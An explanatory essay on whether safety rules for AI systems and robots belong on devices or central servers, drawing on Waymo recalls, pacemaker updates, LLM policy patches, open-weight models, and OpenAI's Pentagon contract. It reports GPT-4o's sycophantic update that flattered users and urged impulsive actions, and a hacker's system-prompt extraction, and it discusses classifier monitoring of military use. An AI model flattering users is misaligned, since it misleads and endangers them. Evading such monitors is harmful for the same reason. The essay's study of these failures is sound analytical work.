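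These vehicles all received the remedy, but they still entered closed lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight such entries between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The last three came three days after Waymo had again narrowed its operations to reduce the cars' exposure to freeway closures, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway driving throughout the country.

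The 11 entries also help check the size of h in the robot example. Over 40 days and 4,488 vehicles, they amount to about one entry per 16,000 vehicle-days, which is not far from the assumed rate of 1 in 10,000. None of them caused a collision or an injury, so the rate of actual harm was lower. The rate per day of freeway driving must have been higher, because not every car uses a freeway every day. Seven cars made the same kind of mistake on one day in May because they all had the same software, which an average doesn't show.

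| Fault | Vehicles recalled | First restriction | Corrected software installed | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving off again beside a stopped school bus | 3,067 | – | 5–17 November 2025 | NHTSA investigating whether the fix failed |
| Flooded roads | 3,791 | 20 April 2026 | No public sign | Final remedy outstanding |
| Freeway work zones | 3,871 | April, then 19 May 2026 | 16–29 June 2026 | New recall after further entries |
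| Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 6 November 2026 | In development | No freeway driving |
| Police directing traffic by hand | 4,488 | – | Completed 6 November 2026 | Fix in place before the recall |

Installing an update on every vehicle does not show that it fixed the problem, as Waymo's school-bus recall illustrates. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records that Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo tested a fix, installed it in stages over 12 days and reported that all affected vehicles had it. Most of the violations that NHTSA is now examining happened after that, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. NHTSA is investigating whether the update failed or the later cases have another cause.

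These figures show a best case for device updates in one respect, because Waymo owns every affected car. It doesn't have to find owners or persuade them to install anything, so the share of cars without the update can fall to zero within two weeks. A robotaxi stores its rules locally, as a phone does, but the fleet operator can take a car out of service until it has updated. Who owns the devices seems to matter at least as much for delivering updates as where the rules are stored.

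The restrictions also had drawbacks. In May Waymo suspended service in six southern cities because of storms and flooding. The Atlanta videographer finished her journey in a car with a human driver. Waymo says that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that is right, every trip that a suspension moves to an ordinary car carries some added risk, which reduces the suspension's net safety benefit. The figure is the company's own and does not compare the two in a flash flood, when suspending the service is probably still the right choice.

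### When an update needs a clinic visit

An update can be far harder to deliver when the device is inside a patient. In August 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced new firmware (built-in software) for about 465,000 Abbott pacemakers in use in the United States. Security flaws in the old firmware could have let someone nearby change a pacemaker's settings or drain its battery, using equipment anyone can buy. The FDA knew of no patient harmed in this way.

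Patients had to visit a clinic for the update, where a staff member held a programming device close to the implant for about three minutes. Meanwhile, the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats per minute, and its life-sustaining functions stayed available. For patients who depend on their pacemaker for every heartbeat, the FDA advised doctors to consider doing the update where temporary pacing equipment was at hand. At three minutes each, updating the pacemakers of 465,000 patients would take more than 23,000 hours, not counting travel, appointments or conversations with the doctor.

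The FDA also published failure rates from the manufacturer's earlier firmware updates. The calculation in the last column applies them to the whole group.

| Outcome of a failed update | Rate | Expected number if all 465,000 patients had the update |
|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker returns to its previous firmware | 0.161% | 749 |
| Pacemaker loses its programmed settings | 0.023% | 107 |
| Pacemaker stops working altogether | 0.003% | 14 |

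Fourteen failed pacemakers among 465,000 is a small risk for each patient, about 1 in 33,000, but nobody had reported an attack. If device failure were the update's only danger, and if an attack would be equally serious, a patient should accept the update only if the chance of an attack over the pacemaker's remaining life was greater than the chance of failure. Nobody could estimate the chance of an attack well. The absence of past attacks was weak evidence that it was low, because attacks may become more likely once a flaw is public. The FDA recommended that patients and doctors discuss the update at the next regular visit, and it advised against removing the pacemakers.

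The unreached share in the formula counts only failed deliveries in the robot example, but in the pacemaker case it may also include patients who made a sensible decision with their doctors not to have the update. A patient who would soon need a replacement pacemaker, for instance, would have had little time to benefit from the update.

### Revising behaviour in the weights

To avoid the side effects of retraining and the cost of sending out a whole new model, developers have looked for ways to add a small set of numbers to a model and leave the rest unchanged.

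When Apple opened its on-device language model to app developers in 2025, it let them train an *adapter*, a file of additional weights that changes the model's behaviour inside one app. An adapter works with only one version of the model, so the developer has to train a new one for every new version. Each adapter takes up about 160 MB.

A pharmacy might train an adapter for Apple's model so that the assistant in its app stops recommending doses. Whenever Apple releases a new model, the pharmacy has to pay to retrain the adapter and test it again, even if its own rule hasn't changed. It also has to keep the old adapter available for customers who haven't updated their phones. If the new adapter isn't ready in time, the app has to switch off the feature on updated phones or use the model without the adapter. A written instruction would carry over to the new model unchanged, though the pharmacy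 would still have to check that the new model follows it.

In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) propose something much smaller, which they call a policy patch. They say companies typically release major new versions of a language model only once or twice a year, which leaves customers with known safety faults in between. Before a language model processes a text, it turns each word or part of a word into a list of numbers. The patch is 50 more of these lists, which don't correspond to real words, and the software puts them in front of every request. Training adjusts only the numbers in the patch.

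The method needs a second, safer model to imitate, and the training has two stages:

1. The safer model answers a set of prompts, and training adjusts the patch until the old model tends to produce the same answers.
2. For each prompt, the safer model's answer is paired with the old model's answer. Training then adjusts the patch so that the old model becomes more likely to give the safer answer and less likely to give its own.

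Before the second stage, a filter discards pairs whose two answers are almost equally risky and pairs where even the preferred answer is too risky. Arif and colleagues found both stages necessary. The first alone kept the text fluent but made it only slightly safer, while the second alone improved safety but damaged the writing.

For the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, the patch has 50 × 4,096 = 204,800 numbers, or 0.003% of the model. At two bytes per number, the patch is about 0.4 MB, while the full model is about 13 GB. Over a 10-megabit-per-second connection, the full model takes almost three hours to download and the patch takes less than a second. A patch file ten times as large would still take only a few seconds. The difference matters most for devices that connect only briefly, which may never finish a 13 GB download and so would not get the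 update.

Arif and colleagues tested the patch's effect on toxic language in three families of models, using prompts chosen to provoke it and 25 answers to each prompt. The patch substantially lowered the toxicity of the worst answers, and fluency stayed close to that of the safer model. The improvement carried over to a second set of prompts not used in training. In a gender bias test with 144 prompts about professions, the patched models came close to models specially trained to reduce such bias. For refusing harmful requests, the researchers report gains comparable to those of models with stronger safety training.

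A short written instruction did much worse than the patch, but the comparison wasn't very demanding, because the instruction for toxicity was only "Generate safe responses." A page of detailed rules with examples might have done better, and people could have read and edited it, whereas nobody can tell which rule a patch contains by reading its 204,800 numbers.

Arif and colleagues compare their patches to software patches, a comparison that works well for delivery but less well for requalification. A software patch may change ten lines in one function, and an engineer can often work out which other functions depend on them. The 50 lists come before every request, so they could affect answers on any subject, and the vendor has to test the patched model as widely as a retrained one. Arif and colleagues recognise part of this, since they measured fluency throughout and general knowledge after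 the toxicity patch. The patch is also specific to the model it was trained for. A model that uses longer lists can't take it at all, and a new version with lists of the same length would still need new training and tests, much as with Apple's adapters. The vendor must also already have a safer model, one without the fault, for the patch to imitate.

### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

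A policy patch only helps customers who install it, and the developer of an open-weight model cannot make anyone install it. OpenAI admits that it cannot revoke access to its downloadable models. Each copy is a file that can run without contacting the developer, so the developer has no connection through which to send a revision and no service to switch off. The developer usually doesn't know who has a copy either, because people pass the file on.

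Taking the weights off the original download page prevents some new downloads but doesn't affect existing copies, and any holder can upload the file somewhere else. A change to the licence may give the developer grounds to sue, but the developer first has to find whoever broke the terms, and the file keeps working in the meantime. Many holders have also compressed the weights to fit a smaller computer or trained the model further for their own purposes. A patch for the original may not work properly on these versions, and their makers would have to decide whether to adapt it.

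The developer can still publish a safer version and recommend it, and many holders will probably switch. A company that uses the model to answer customers, for example, has good reason to want fewer scandals. But some holders will keep the old version because it does what the new one refuses to do, and their rate of harm may be well above the average rate h. Suppose that 95% of holders switch to a version that completely removes the fault, but the other 5% were already causing 80% of the harm. Reach is then 95%, but the revision has prevented only 20% of the harm.

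This problem gets worse with time because a model file doesn't wear out. Pacemakers and delivery robots have to be replaced, so even those that never received an update eventually go out of use. People may stop using an old model once better ones are available, which lowers the harm in practice, but the developer can't set a date after which the last copy stops working.

A developer who intends to release weights has to do the expensive testing before release, because afterwards it can't repair the copies that people already have. It could first offer the model from its own servers for several months, correct the faults that users find, and publish the weights once they are finding fewer new ones. This delays the benefits of open release and won't expose every fault, since some people may wait for the weights before they try to remove the model's safeguards. But it lets the developer find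 some of the faults while it can still correct them for everybody.

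## The argument for keeping the rules on a central server

A developer that never releases its weights doesn't have to worry about copies it can't repair. Customers send their requests to its servers, where the model and the safety rules both run, and an engineer who changes a rule there changes it for everyone. That is the main attraction of a central service, and it depends on four premises:

1. Every consequential request, meaning any request whose answer could lead to serious harm, passes through the server.
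2. A change on the server governs the next request.
3. The provider sees enough of what happens to know what to change.
4. The provider remains able and willing to run the service.

If all four are true, the provider can find a fault, correct it, and know that no instance is still applying the old rule. But any of them can fail on its own. If customers can bypass the server, even the best rules on it don't protect them. And a provider that can change any rule within a minute gains little if it doesn't know which rule is at fault.

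The first premise doesn't hold for the delivery robots, because they can't wait for a server before braking. The argument fits a chat service much better, since every answer passes through the provider's computers before reaching the user.

### How OpenAI withdrew a faulty update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

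| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins sending out the update |
| Friday 25 April | All users have it |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | OpenAI monitors use and feedback, and by Sunday the fault is clear |
| Late on Sunday night | OpenAI changes the system prompt |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI begins to restore the previous version |
| About 24 hours later | The rollback is complete |

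OpenAI changed the system prompt first because it wanted to reduce the harm quickly. Willison (2025), a software developer who follows language models closely, reads this change as a temporary fix until the old version was back. OpenAI hasn't published a measurement of how much the new prompt helped. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the model into revealing the earlier prompt, which he then compared with the later one.

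The second premise therefore held well for a few lines of text and less well for the model itself. The full rollback was still fast, but it took about a day because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. If OpenAI moved its users back at an even rate, an average of half of them were still on the faulty version during those 24 hours, so the integral in the earlier formula is 0.5 days. For a device update that half the remaining users install each week, the integral is 10.1 days.

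By the same arithmetic, the update was in use for the equivalent of about four days across all users: half a day while it spread, three days at full reach and half a day while OpenAI withdrew it. This ignores any good the new prompt did. Catching the fault in testing would have avoided all four days, and an instant rollback on Monday only half a day.

OpenAI could also fix the problem easily by restoring the previous version, which had been in use until a few days earlier. If GPT-4o had been sycophantic from the beginning, OpenAI would have had to rely on the system prompt until it had trained a better model. Even so, no rollback could undo the effects of advice that people had already followed.

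The episode gives less support to the idea that the provider sees enough. OpenAI had run automated tests, asked experts to try the model and given it to a small group of users, and it still released the update. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The trial with a small group also relied on measures such as ratings and preferences, on which a model that has learned to please people will tend to do well. Those users seemed to like the new version.

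Some of the expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update because the numbers were favourable. It now calls this the wrong decision and has committed to letting concerns about behaviour block a release, even when the numbers look good. OpenAI found what its tests had missed by watching real use for two days. A company whose model ran only on customers' own computers would have had much less to watch.

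### The teddy bear that could switch models

GPT-4o was also the default model in Kumma, a $99 teddy bear (Fox Business, *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*). FoloToy, the Singapore company that sells it, sends the child's words to a language model over the internet. On 13 November 2025, the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported that the bear had explained sexual fetishes and told the group's testers how to find and light matches.

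OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access to its models almost at once. CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* (2025) reports that PIRG said on 14 November that OpenAI had confirmed the suspension. Futurism reported that FoloToy first promised to withdraw only the bear, but then pulled all its products. The suspension stopped the toys from using GPT-4o without anyone having to collect them, which is a large advantage over storing the model inside the bear when a fault is this serious.

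However, OpenAI acted after outsiders had told it about the problem. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) describes the suspension as following PIRG's report, and PIRG's researchers had found the fault by talking to the toy. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI had noticed anything earlier. FoloToy knew that its customers were children, but a model provider receives text from thousands of developers, and a question about matches from a camper looks much like one from a five-year-old unless the developer has indicated who is speaking.

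The bear could also get answers without OpenAI's server. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* reported that FoloToy let customers choose among several models, and that the tips on finding knives, pills and matches came from tests with a model from Mistral, a French company. OpenAI had no control over those answers. AFP's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reported that, after the suspension, FoloToy's website listed Coze, a service from the Chinese company ByteDance, as the bear's new source of conversation.

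FoloToy's own cloud, by contrast, could apply one set of rules for children to every model the customer might choose, so a customer could not have avoided them by switching from GPT-4o to Mistral. The first premise therefore has to be about a particular server, because it was false of OpenAI's server and probably true of FoloToy's, even though both were central.

Malay Mail (2025) reported that the bear was on sale again by 28 November. FoloToy said it had spent a full week on review and testing and had deployed stronger safety rules through its cloud. Its customer portal now offered two versions of GPT-5.1, a newer OpenAI model. Neither company told Landymore whether OpenAI had formally restored access, and he thought most of the improvement came from replacing GPT-4o. The bear no longer gave its earlier answers about matches and fetishes when PIRG retested it in December, according to *Chatbot-powered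 toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. The repair seems to have worked for the faults PIRG had found. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote PIRG's report, had called removing one product from the market "far from a systemic fix", since shops still sold plenty of other AI toys.

### What happened to Moxie when its maker closed

FoloToy could use another supplier after losing one, but the owners of Moxie had no such alternative. Moxie is a robot that Embodied released in 2020 for children between five and ten. To hold a conversation, it needs a constant connection to a language model in the cloud, as Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* explains. Its safety rules were in the cloud too. HotHardware's *AI Robot Maker Pulls The Plug Forcing Children To Deal With Loss* describes KidFilter, software that checked whether each conversation kept to topics suitable for children.

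In December 2024 Embodied announced that it was closing because an investor had withdrawn at the last minute and a funding round had collapsed. Embodied's *Closing FAQs* told owners that their Moxie robots would stop working when the servers did, probably within days. Owners would get no refund for the $800 robot, and the terms of service allowed Embodied to end the service at any time without notice. The company also said that running Moxie locally could not replicate its cloud services.

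This turned out to be too pessimistic. Later that month, AppleInsider reported a plan for OpenMoxie, a program that would do the work of Embodied's servers on a computer in the owner's home. Embodied then released it, and *OpenMoxie Release*, the company's letter to owners, explained what they had to do. Each robot first needed one last update from Embodied, which could take up to an hour to install. The cloud servers would shut down by 30 January 2025, and after that a robot without the update and a working OpenMoxie installation would be useless. A family that had put Moxie away over Christmas could easily miss the date.

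The closure alone did not make the robots dangerous, because a toy that cannot reach its server stays silent and needs no filter. (Losing the connection could be dangerous for a pacemaker or a car, but that belongs to the case for local rules.) The safety problem arises when an owner gets the robot working again. Embodied's letter doesn't mention KidFilter, and it states that the company will provide no support, maintenance or patches. If a parent later finds that the robot talks about something unsuitable, there is no provider to report it to, so the fault has to be corrected by the parent or by a volunteer on the internet forum to which Embodied directed its customers.

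Embodied wanted to keep the service going but ran out of money. A healthy company might also close a service that loses money, particularly if customers pay once for a product that costs money to run every month. Anyone who relies on central rules for a durable product should therefore plan for the end of the service. Embodied could have prepared the local server, with a local version of its filter, before it sold the first robot, though it is less clear whether it could have afforded to.

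### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

The argument for central rules is harder to make when the customer is a government that keeps its work secret. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to develop prototypes for military use. Early in 2026 the department wanted to extend the contracts to its classified networks. Anthropic says its talks failed because the department refused to put bans on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance in the contract. The Trump administration then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but a federal judge overturned the designation in late August. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the department on 27 February.

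In OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company set three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons systems, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. It argued that other AI companies had relied mainly on written terms of use in their national security work, while it would have technical control as well. Its case follows the argument for a central server closely:

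- The models run only in the cloud. OpenAI does not put them on *edge devices*, meaning computers in the field such as the one inside a drone.
- OpenAI runs the surrounding safety software itself, keeps "full discretion" over it, and does not supply models without safety training.
- It can check independently that nobody crosses the limits, "including running and updating classifiers".
- OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances take part in the work.
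- If the government breaks the terms, OpenAI can end the contract.

On 2 March the two sides added wording to the contract against the deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through commercially purchased data. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said intelligence agencies could use the models only after another change to the contract.

#### Whether a model in a data centre can direct a weapon

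OpenAI says the cloud-only rule keeps its models out of fully autonomous weapons, because such weapons would need a model on board. The reasoning is that an enemy can cut a drone's connection to a data centre, so a weapon that decides for itself cannot depend on one.

Anthropic rejects this reasoning. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* cites a report in The Atlantic that calls the distinction between cloud and edge "less a wall and more of a gradient". Drones can belong to networks that include cloud data centres, and armed forces want to keep them connected to the most capable models for as long as possible. The article also cites an unnamed source familiar with the negotiations, who told The Verge that most of the decisions leading up to a strike depend on powerful programs in the cloud, even if a local computer makes the last one. In drones of a kind already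 used in Ukraine, a cheap onboard computer often recognises the target while the rest of the processing happens elsewhere.

Suppose a model in a data centre analyses surveillance video, ranks ten vehicles as targets and sends the position of the first to a drone. A small vision model on the drone follows the vehicle and steers the final approach, even after jamming has cut the connection. The large model chose the target, although it ran only in the data centre. If no person reviewed the ranking, the two models together would seem to count as an autonomous weapon.

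OpenAI is right in the narrower case of a weapon that uses a single large model to see, decide and steer, all within a fraction of a second, because that weapon does need the model on board. But OpenAI's limit forbids using its technology "to direct" autonomous weapons, and choosing the target is a large part of directing one. Transformer points out that there is no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, which makes it easier for both companies to describe the same arrangement differently.

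The cloud-only rule is still worth having. In the example, the request to rank the vehicles goes to a server running OpenAI's safety software, where a classifier could block it. If the model were on the drone, OpenAI couldn't do this. The rule therefore lets OpenAI check each request, though this is weaker than the physical barrier OpenAI claims. How useful the check is depends on what the classifier can detect and what OpenAI may do with the result.

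#### What OpenAI can see, and what it may block

The Verge's source doubted that classifiers could confirm whether a person had reviewed a decision before a strike. This seems correct, because a request to rank ten vehicles has the same wording whether an officer will study the answer or a program will send it straight to a drone. The fact the classifier needs is outside the interface, as the wheelchair was for the robot's map check. The Pentagon could attach a named officer's signed approval to each such request, but OpenAI would then have to trust the system that issues the signatures, and an approval doesn't prove that the officer thought about the decision.

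A classified network adds another difficulty because OpenAI's ordinary staff can't look through the logs, so the company's knowledge depends on employees with clearances. OpenAI hasn't said how many there are, which records they can read, or how a new classifier gets onto the network. If someone has to bring each new version in through a controlled channel and wait for approval, changes won't take effect until that process is complete. The server may then be central for its military users but resemble a remote device from OpenAI's side. OpenAI responds that its safety researchers remain "in the loop" and will help to improve the systems over time. That is an advantage over selling the software and having no further involvement, but outsiders can't judge how large it is.

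It is also unclear whether OpenAI has the authority to enforce its own limits. The contract allows the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes". It rules out independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", whereas OpenAI's own limit has no such condition. The Pentagon directive that the contract cites requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't ban autonomous weapons. According to The Verge's source, OpenAI's classifiers would not be allowed to block an action that the government had determined to be legal. OpenAI maintains that it has full control over its safety software. These claims are compatible only if OpenAI may block a lawful request without breaching the contract, and the published extract doesn't settle whether it may. Altman reportedly told his staff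 that the company does not "get to make operational decisions" about the Pentagon's use of its technology.

Critics also asked what would happen if the government changed its rules. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons laws and policies as they exist today, so a later change would not loosen the limits. This is convincing for the weapons directive, which the extract cites by date (25 January 2023). It is less convincing for the clause on human control, which refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without giving a date.

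The right to end the contract is a weak tool for ordinary faults. OpenAI would first have to discover a violation, then choose between cutting off a customer with soldiers in the field and doing nothing drastic. That would be a harder decision than cutting off a teddy bear, which took a day. OpenAI says it doesn't expect the government to break the terms.

#### What the contract records add

In September 2026 The Intercept published *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), based on more than 400 pages of contract papers it obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The article reports that the government had blacked out large parts of many of them. Only one contract in the set concerns OpenAI's work on classified networks. All four companies' agreements provide for two-way information sharing, so OpenAI has some contractual basis for learning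 how the military uses its models. The Intercept also reported that the companies had to give the Pentagon forecasts of the risks their future models might pose.

The most disputed passage is a definition of "OpenAI Mission Models". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that contract version P00003 describes them as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was an early draft, that it rejected the wording and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI.

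There are reasons to doubt this account. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of a version P00003. The government's lawyer first confirmed that the disputed document was the signed version, withdrew that hours later, and eventually said it was not the final one. He promised the correct document but gave no date. The classified agreement of 27 February has a section with the same heading, "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models", but the government has blacked out all its text.

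The Pentagon wanted the clause, since OpenAI itself says the department proposed the wording, but the records don't establish that OpenAI agreed to it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks "minimal refusal" probably means a model with few or no safeguards. It could also mean something milder. An ordinary chatbot may refuse to discuss an air strike at all, which makes it useless to a military analyst, and OpenAI could train the model to refuse less while its classifiers still blocked forbidden uses. The classifiers would then have to enforce nearly all the limits, and they would have to tell whether a person had reviewed a target.

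Keeping the rules on a central server makes them easy to tighten or relax. The argument for doing so depends on the provider using this power to correct faults. A large customer can press the provider to relax the rules instead, and if the contract is secret, hardly anyone outside will know.

#### How matters stood in November 2026

OpenAI still describes its contracts in terms of the same three limits. It repeated them in July, when it also said that companies should help inform decisions about AI in national security, "not make them alone", and supported legislation on the riskiest military uses. OpenAI's principles, published that month, are worded slightly differently. They exclude support for high-stakes decisions, including the use of force, "without appropriate human judgment and accountability". This is close to the Pentagon directive and leaves more room for interpretation than a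 ban on directing autonomous weapons. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still gave the contractual limits in their original form.

In August, OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) announced an initiative to give oversight bodies the expertise and tools to examine how governments use AI. These bodies could, at least in principle, see the classified records that journalists cannot.

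The Pentagon's monitoring appears uneven. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each from a different military AI project. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. The Pentagon division that helps staff apply its guidelines had filled only three of ten authorised posts by February. The survey covers only a small share of the more than 300 projects, some at an early stage, and doesn't single out OpenAI's models. But where the military doesn't monitor a system itself, OpenAI's classifiers and cleared employees may be the only ones able to notice a fault.

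## The argument for keeping the rules on the device

A server can help only if its answer arrives in time. A drone under jamming gets no answer at all, and a delivery robot about to hit a cyclist gets one too late. There are four separate reasons for keeping rules on the device:

1. Some hazards develop faster than a message can travel to a server and back.
2. Connections fail, sometimes because of the same event that creates the danger.
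3. Only the component next to the *actuator*, the motor or other part that carries out an action, sees the action in its final form.
4. Personal data need not leave the device.

One of these reasons can apply to a product without the others. A chatbot on a phone doesn't control any brakes, for example, but people tell it a great deal about themselves.

### Hazards that develop faster than a reply

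If a round trip to a server takes 200 milliseconds (ms), a robot moving at 2 m/s travels 0.4 m before the reply arrives, and a car at 30 m/s (108 km/h) travels 6 m. Braking adds to that distance. A robot that slows at 2 m/s² needs 2² / (2 × 2) = 1 m to stop, or 1.4 m if it first waits for the server. If a toddler steps out 1.2 m ahead, the robot stops in time only if it can apply its rules without waiting for the server.

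A car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 64 m to stop. If it needs another 6 m, a car that would have stopped just short of an obstacle reaches it with 6 m of braking still to do, at √(2 × 7 × 6) = 9.2 m/s, or 33 km/h, which can kill a pedestrian.

A faster network shortens these distances. With a round trip of 20 ms, the car travels only 0.6 m. But the designer also has to plan for the slowest replies. If a reply occasionally takes two seconds, the car travels 60 m in that time.

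The speed argument applies to fewer rules than it might seem. A server can safely make a decision if the time until harm is longer than the round trip, the server's computing time and the device's stopping time combined. Emergency braking fails this test, but closing a street to robots or approving a large bank transfer passes it easily. Speed is therefore a good reason to put the braking rule on the robot, but not the school rule.

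### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, as Fortune (2025) reported. Traffic lights went dark. Some of Waymo's robotaxis stopped before intersections with their hazard lights blinking, and others stopped in the middle, so drivers had to swerve around them.

The cars did have a rule for dark traffic lights. According to Waymo's account of the day, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they treat such an intersection as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that their choice is safe. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked during smaller outages. That Saturday its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited in the road for an answer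 and added to the congestion.

An example with invented figures shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 800 cars share 40 remote staff who each answer two requests a minute, for a total of 80 a minute. If every car asks once an hour, about 13 requests arrive each minute and hardly anyone waits. In a power cut, a car might need an answer after every five minutes of driving. Even working without a break, the staff can answer each car only once every ten minutes (800 / 80), so each car drives for five minutes and then waits for five. Half the fleet is then standing still at any moment, much of it at intersections.

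In its account, Waymo doesn't mention a lost connection. When the city asked residents to stay off the streets, the company paused the service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves, so it could evidently still reach them. There were too few people to answer the cars' requests for help. A central decision point can therefore fail even when every connection works, because one event can cause the whole fleet to send requests at once.

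Waymo responded with a fleet-wide update that gives the cars information about regional outages, so that they cross dark intersections more decisively. The car now makes more of the decision itself, although it still has to learn of an outage from outside. The change may also remove some protection, because the cars ask remote staff less often. Waymo doesn't say how often staff had corrected a car's choice, so outsiders can't tell how much protection is lost.

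Letting the cars make more decisions would not have solved every problem that day. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require freeing one particular car first, and a car can't work out the right order from its own cameras.

A lost connection also stops new rules from arriving, so harm builds up as it does with any slow device update. How much this matters depends on the rule. "Brake for people" will still be right next year, but a map of closed streets may be wrong by the evening. A time limit on the rules and a safe fallback can reduce the danger. Even so, staleness is a strong objection to keeping quickly changing rules only on the device, though only a weak objection to keeping the braking rule there.

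### What only the last component can check

The best-known argument for placing a function at the edge of a system comes from computer networks. Saltzer, Reed and Clark, in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), considered where such a network should guard against errors. In their main example, a file has to get from the disk of computer A to the disk of computer B:

1. A program on A reads the file from the disk.
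2. Communication software on A splits the file into packets.
3. The network carries the packets to B.
4. Communication software on B passes the data to the receiving program.
5. That program writes the file to B's disk.

A faulty disk, a copying mistake, a lost packet or a crash can damage the file, and damage can occur at every step. If the network checks each packet perfectly, it still protects only the third step. To detect damage from any step, B reads the finished file back from its disk and computes a checksum, a short number derived from the contents. B sends it to A, which compares it with the checksum of the original and starts again if they differ. This check covers all five steps, and the program needs it however reliable the network is.

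Saltzer, Reed and Clark concluded that some functions can be "completely and correctly" implemented only with the knowledge and help of the application at the endpoints. Checks inside the network can still save time. If the network loses one packet in a hundred, a long file will almost never arrive whole, and catching the losses early avoids repeatedly restarting the transfer.

They also described a real failure at M.I.T. A network there checked packets on each hop between its gateways, so programmers assumed that their data was safe. But one gateway swapped two neighbouring bytes about once in every million bytes while copying data in its own memory, where no check applied. The swaps corrupted source files of an operating system, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old printouts.

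A server that approves a delivery robot's route is in a similar position to the network. After the approval, the robot's controller turns the route into wheel speeds and steers around obstacles. A unit conversion error could double the speed, and the server would not detect it. A check between the controller and the motors can catch such errors, whichever earlier step caused them. The argument also applies to updates. Saltzer and colleagues observed that a network can confirm that a message arrived, but only the application can report "I did it". Similarly, a robot's confirmation that it received a new map doesn't prove that it is using the map.

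So the case for a final check applies well to safety, but the idea that earlier checks only save time does not. *SAFESHIELD*, the design that checks a request on arrival and the answer before release, reports a test with 400 harmful requests. The system gave harmful answers to 0.25% of them with both checks and 6.75% with only the final check. The early check also cut the average time from about 4 seconds to 0.3, because the system no longer wrote answers to requests it had already rejected.

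The final check can also lack information that earlier components had. In another test, SAFESHIELD answered 200 questions from retrieved documents. The final check made the right decision on 96.0% of the answers when it had access to those documents. Without them, the figure fell to 69.5%, and the share of answers it blocked rose from 5.5% to 34.0%. A robot's last check may likewise have data on every movement but no information that a street has closed.

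This difference arises because a checksum can show whether a file matches the original, but no equivalent test exists for safety. A file transfer can also start again after an error, whereas a robot can't undo a collision, so it has to check each action beforehand with whatever information it has by then.

#### Where the end is, and who controls it

Saltzer and colleagues call their argument a guideline, not an absolute rule, and advise care in identifying the endpoints (reproduced in notes from UT Austin, 2025). Moors repeats their example in *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"*: the endpoints of a telephone conversation are the people, not the telephones. A check next to the actuator is on the device for most robots, but often not for software. A delivery robot's relevant endpoint is its motor controller. When a software agent pays bills, the money moves at the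 bank, so the argument favours a final check on the bank's server and not on the laptop where the agent runs.

Moors argues that where to put a function depends largely on trust. Someone who transfers a file wants it to arrive intact and has no reason to tamper with the checksum. The owner of a device may well want to remove a safety rule, so a rule meant to restrain whoever controls the device has to be kept somewhere else. Saltzer and colleagues similarly thought that an application should normally encrypt its own messages, but that encryption by the network was also useful to stop a misbehaving user or program from deliberately sending out unencrypted information.

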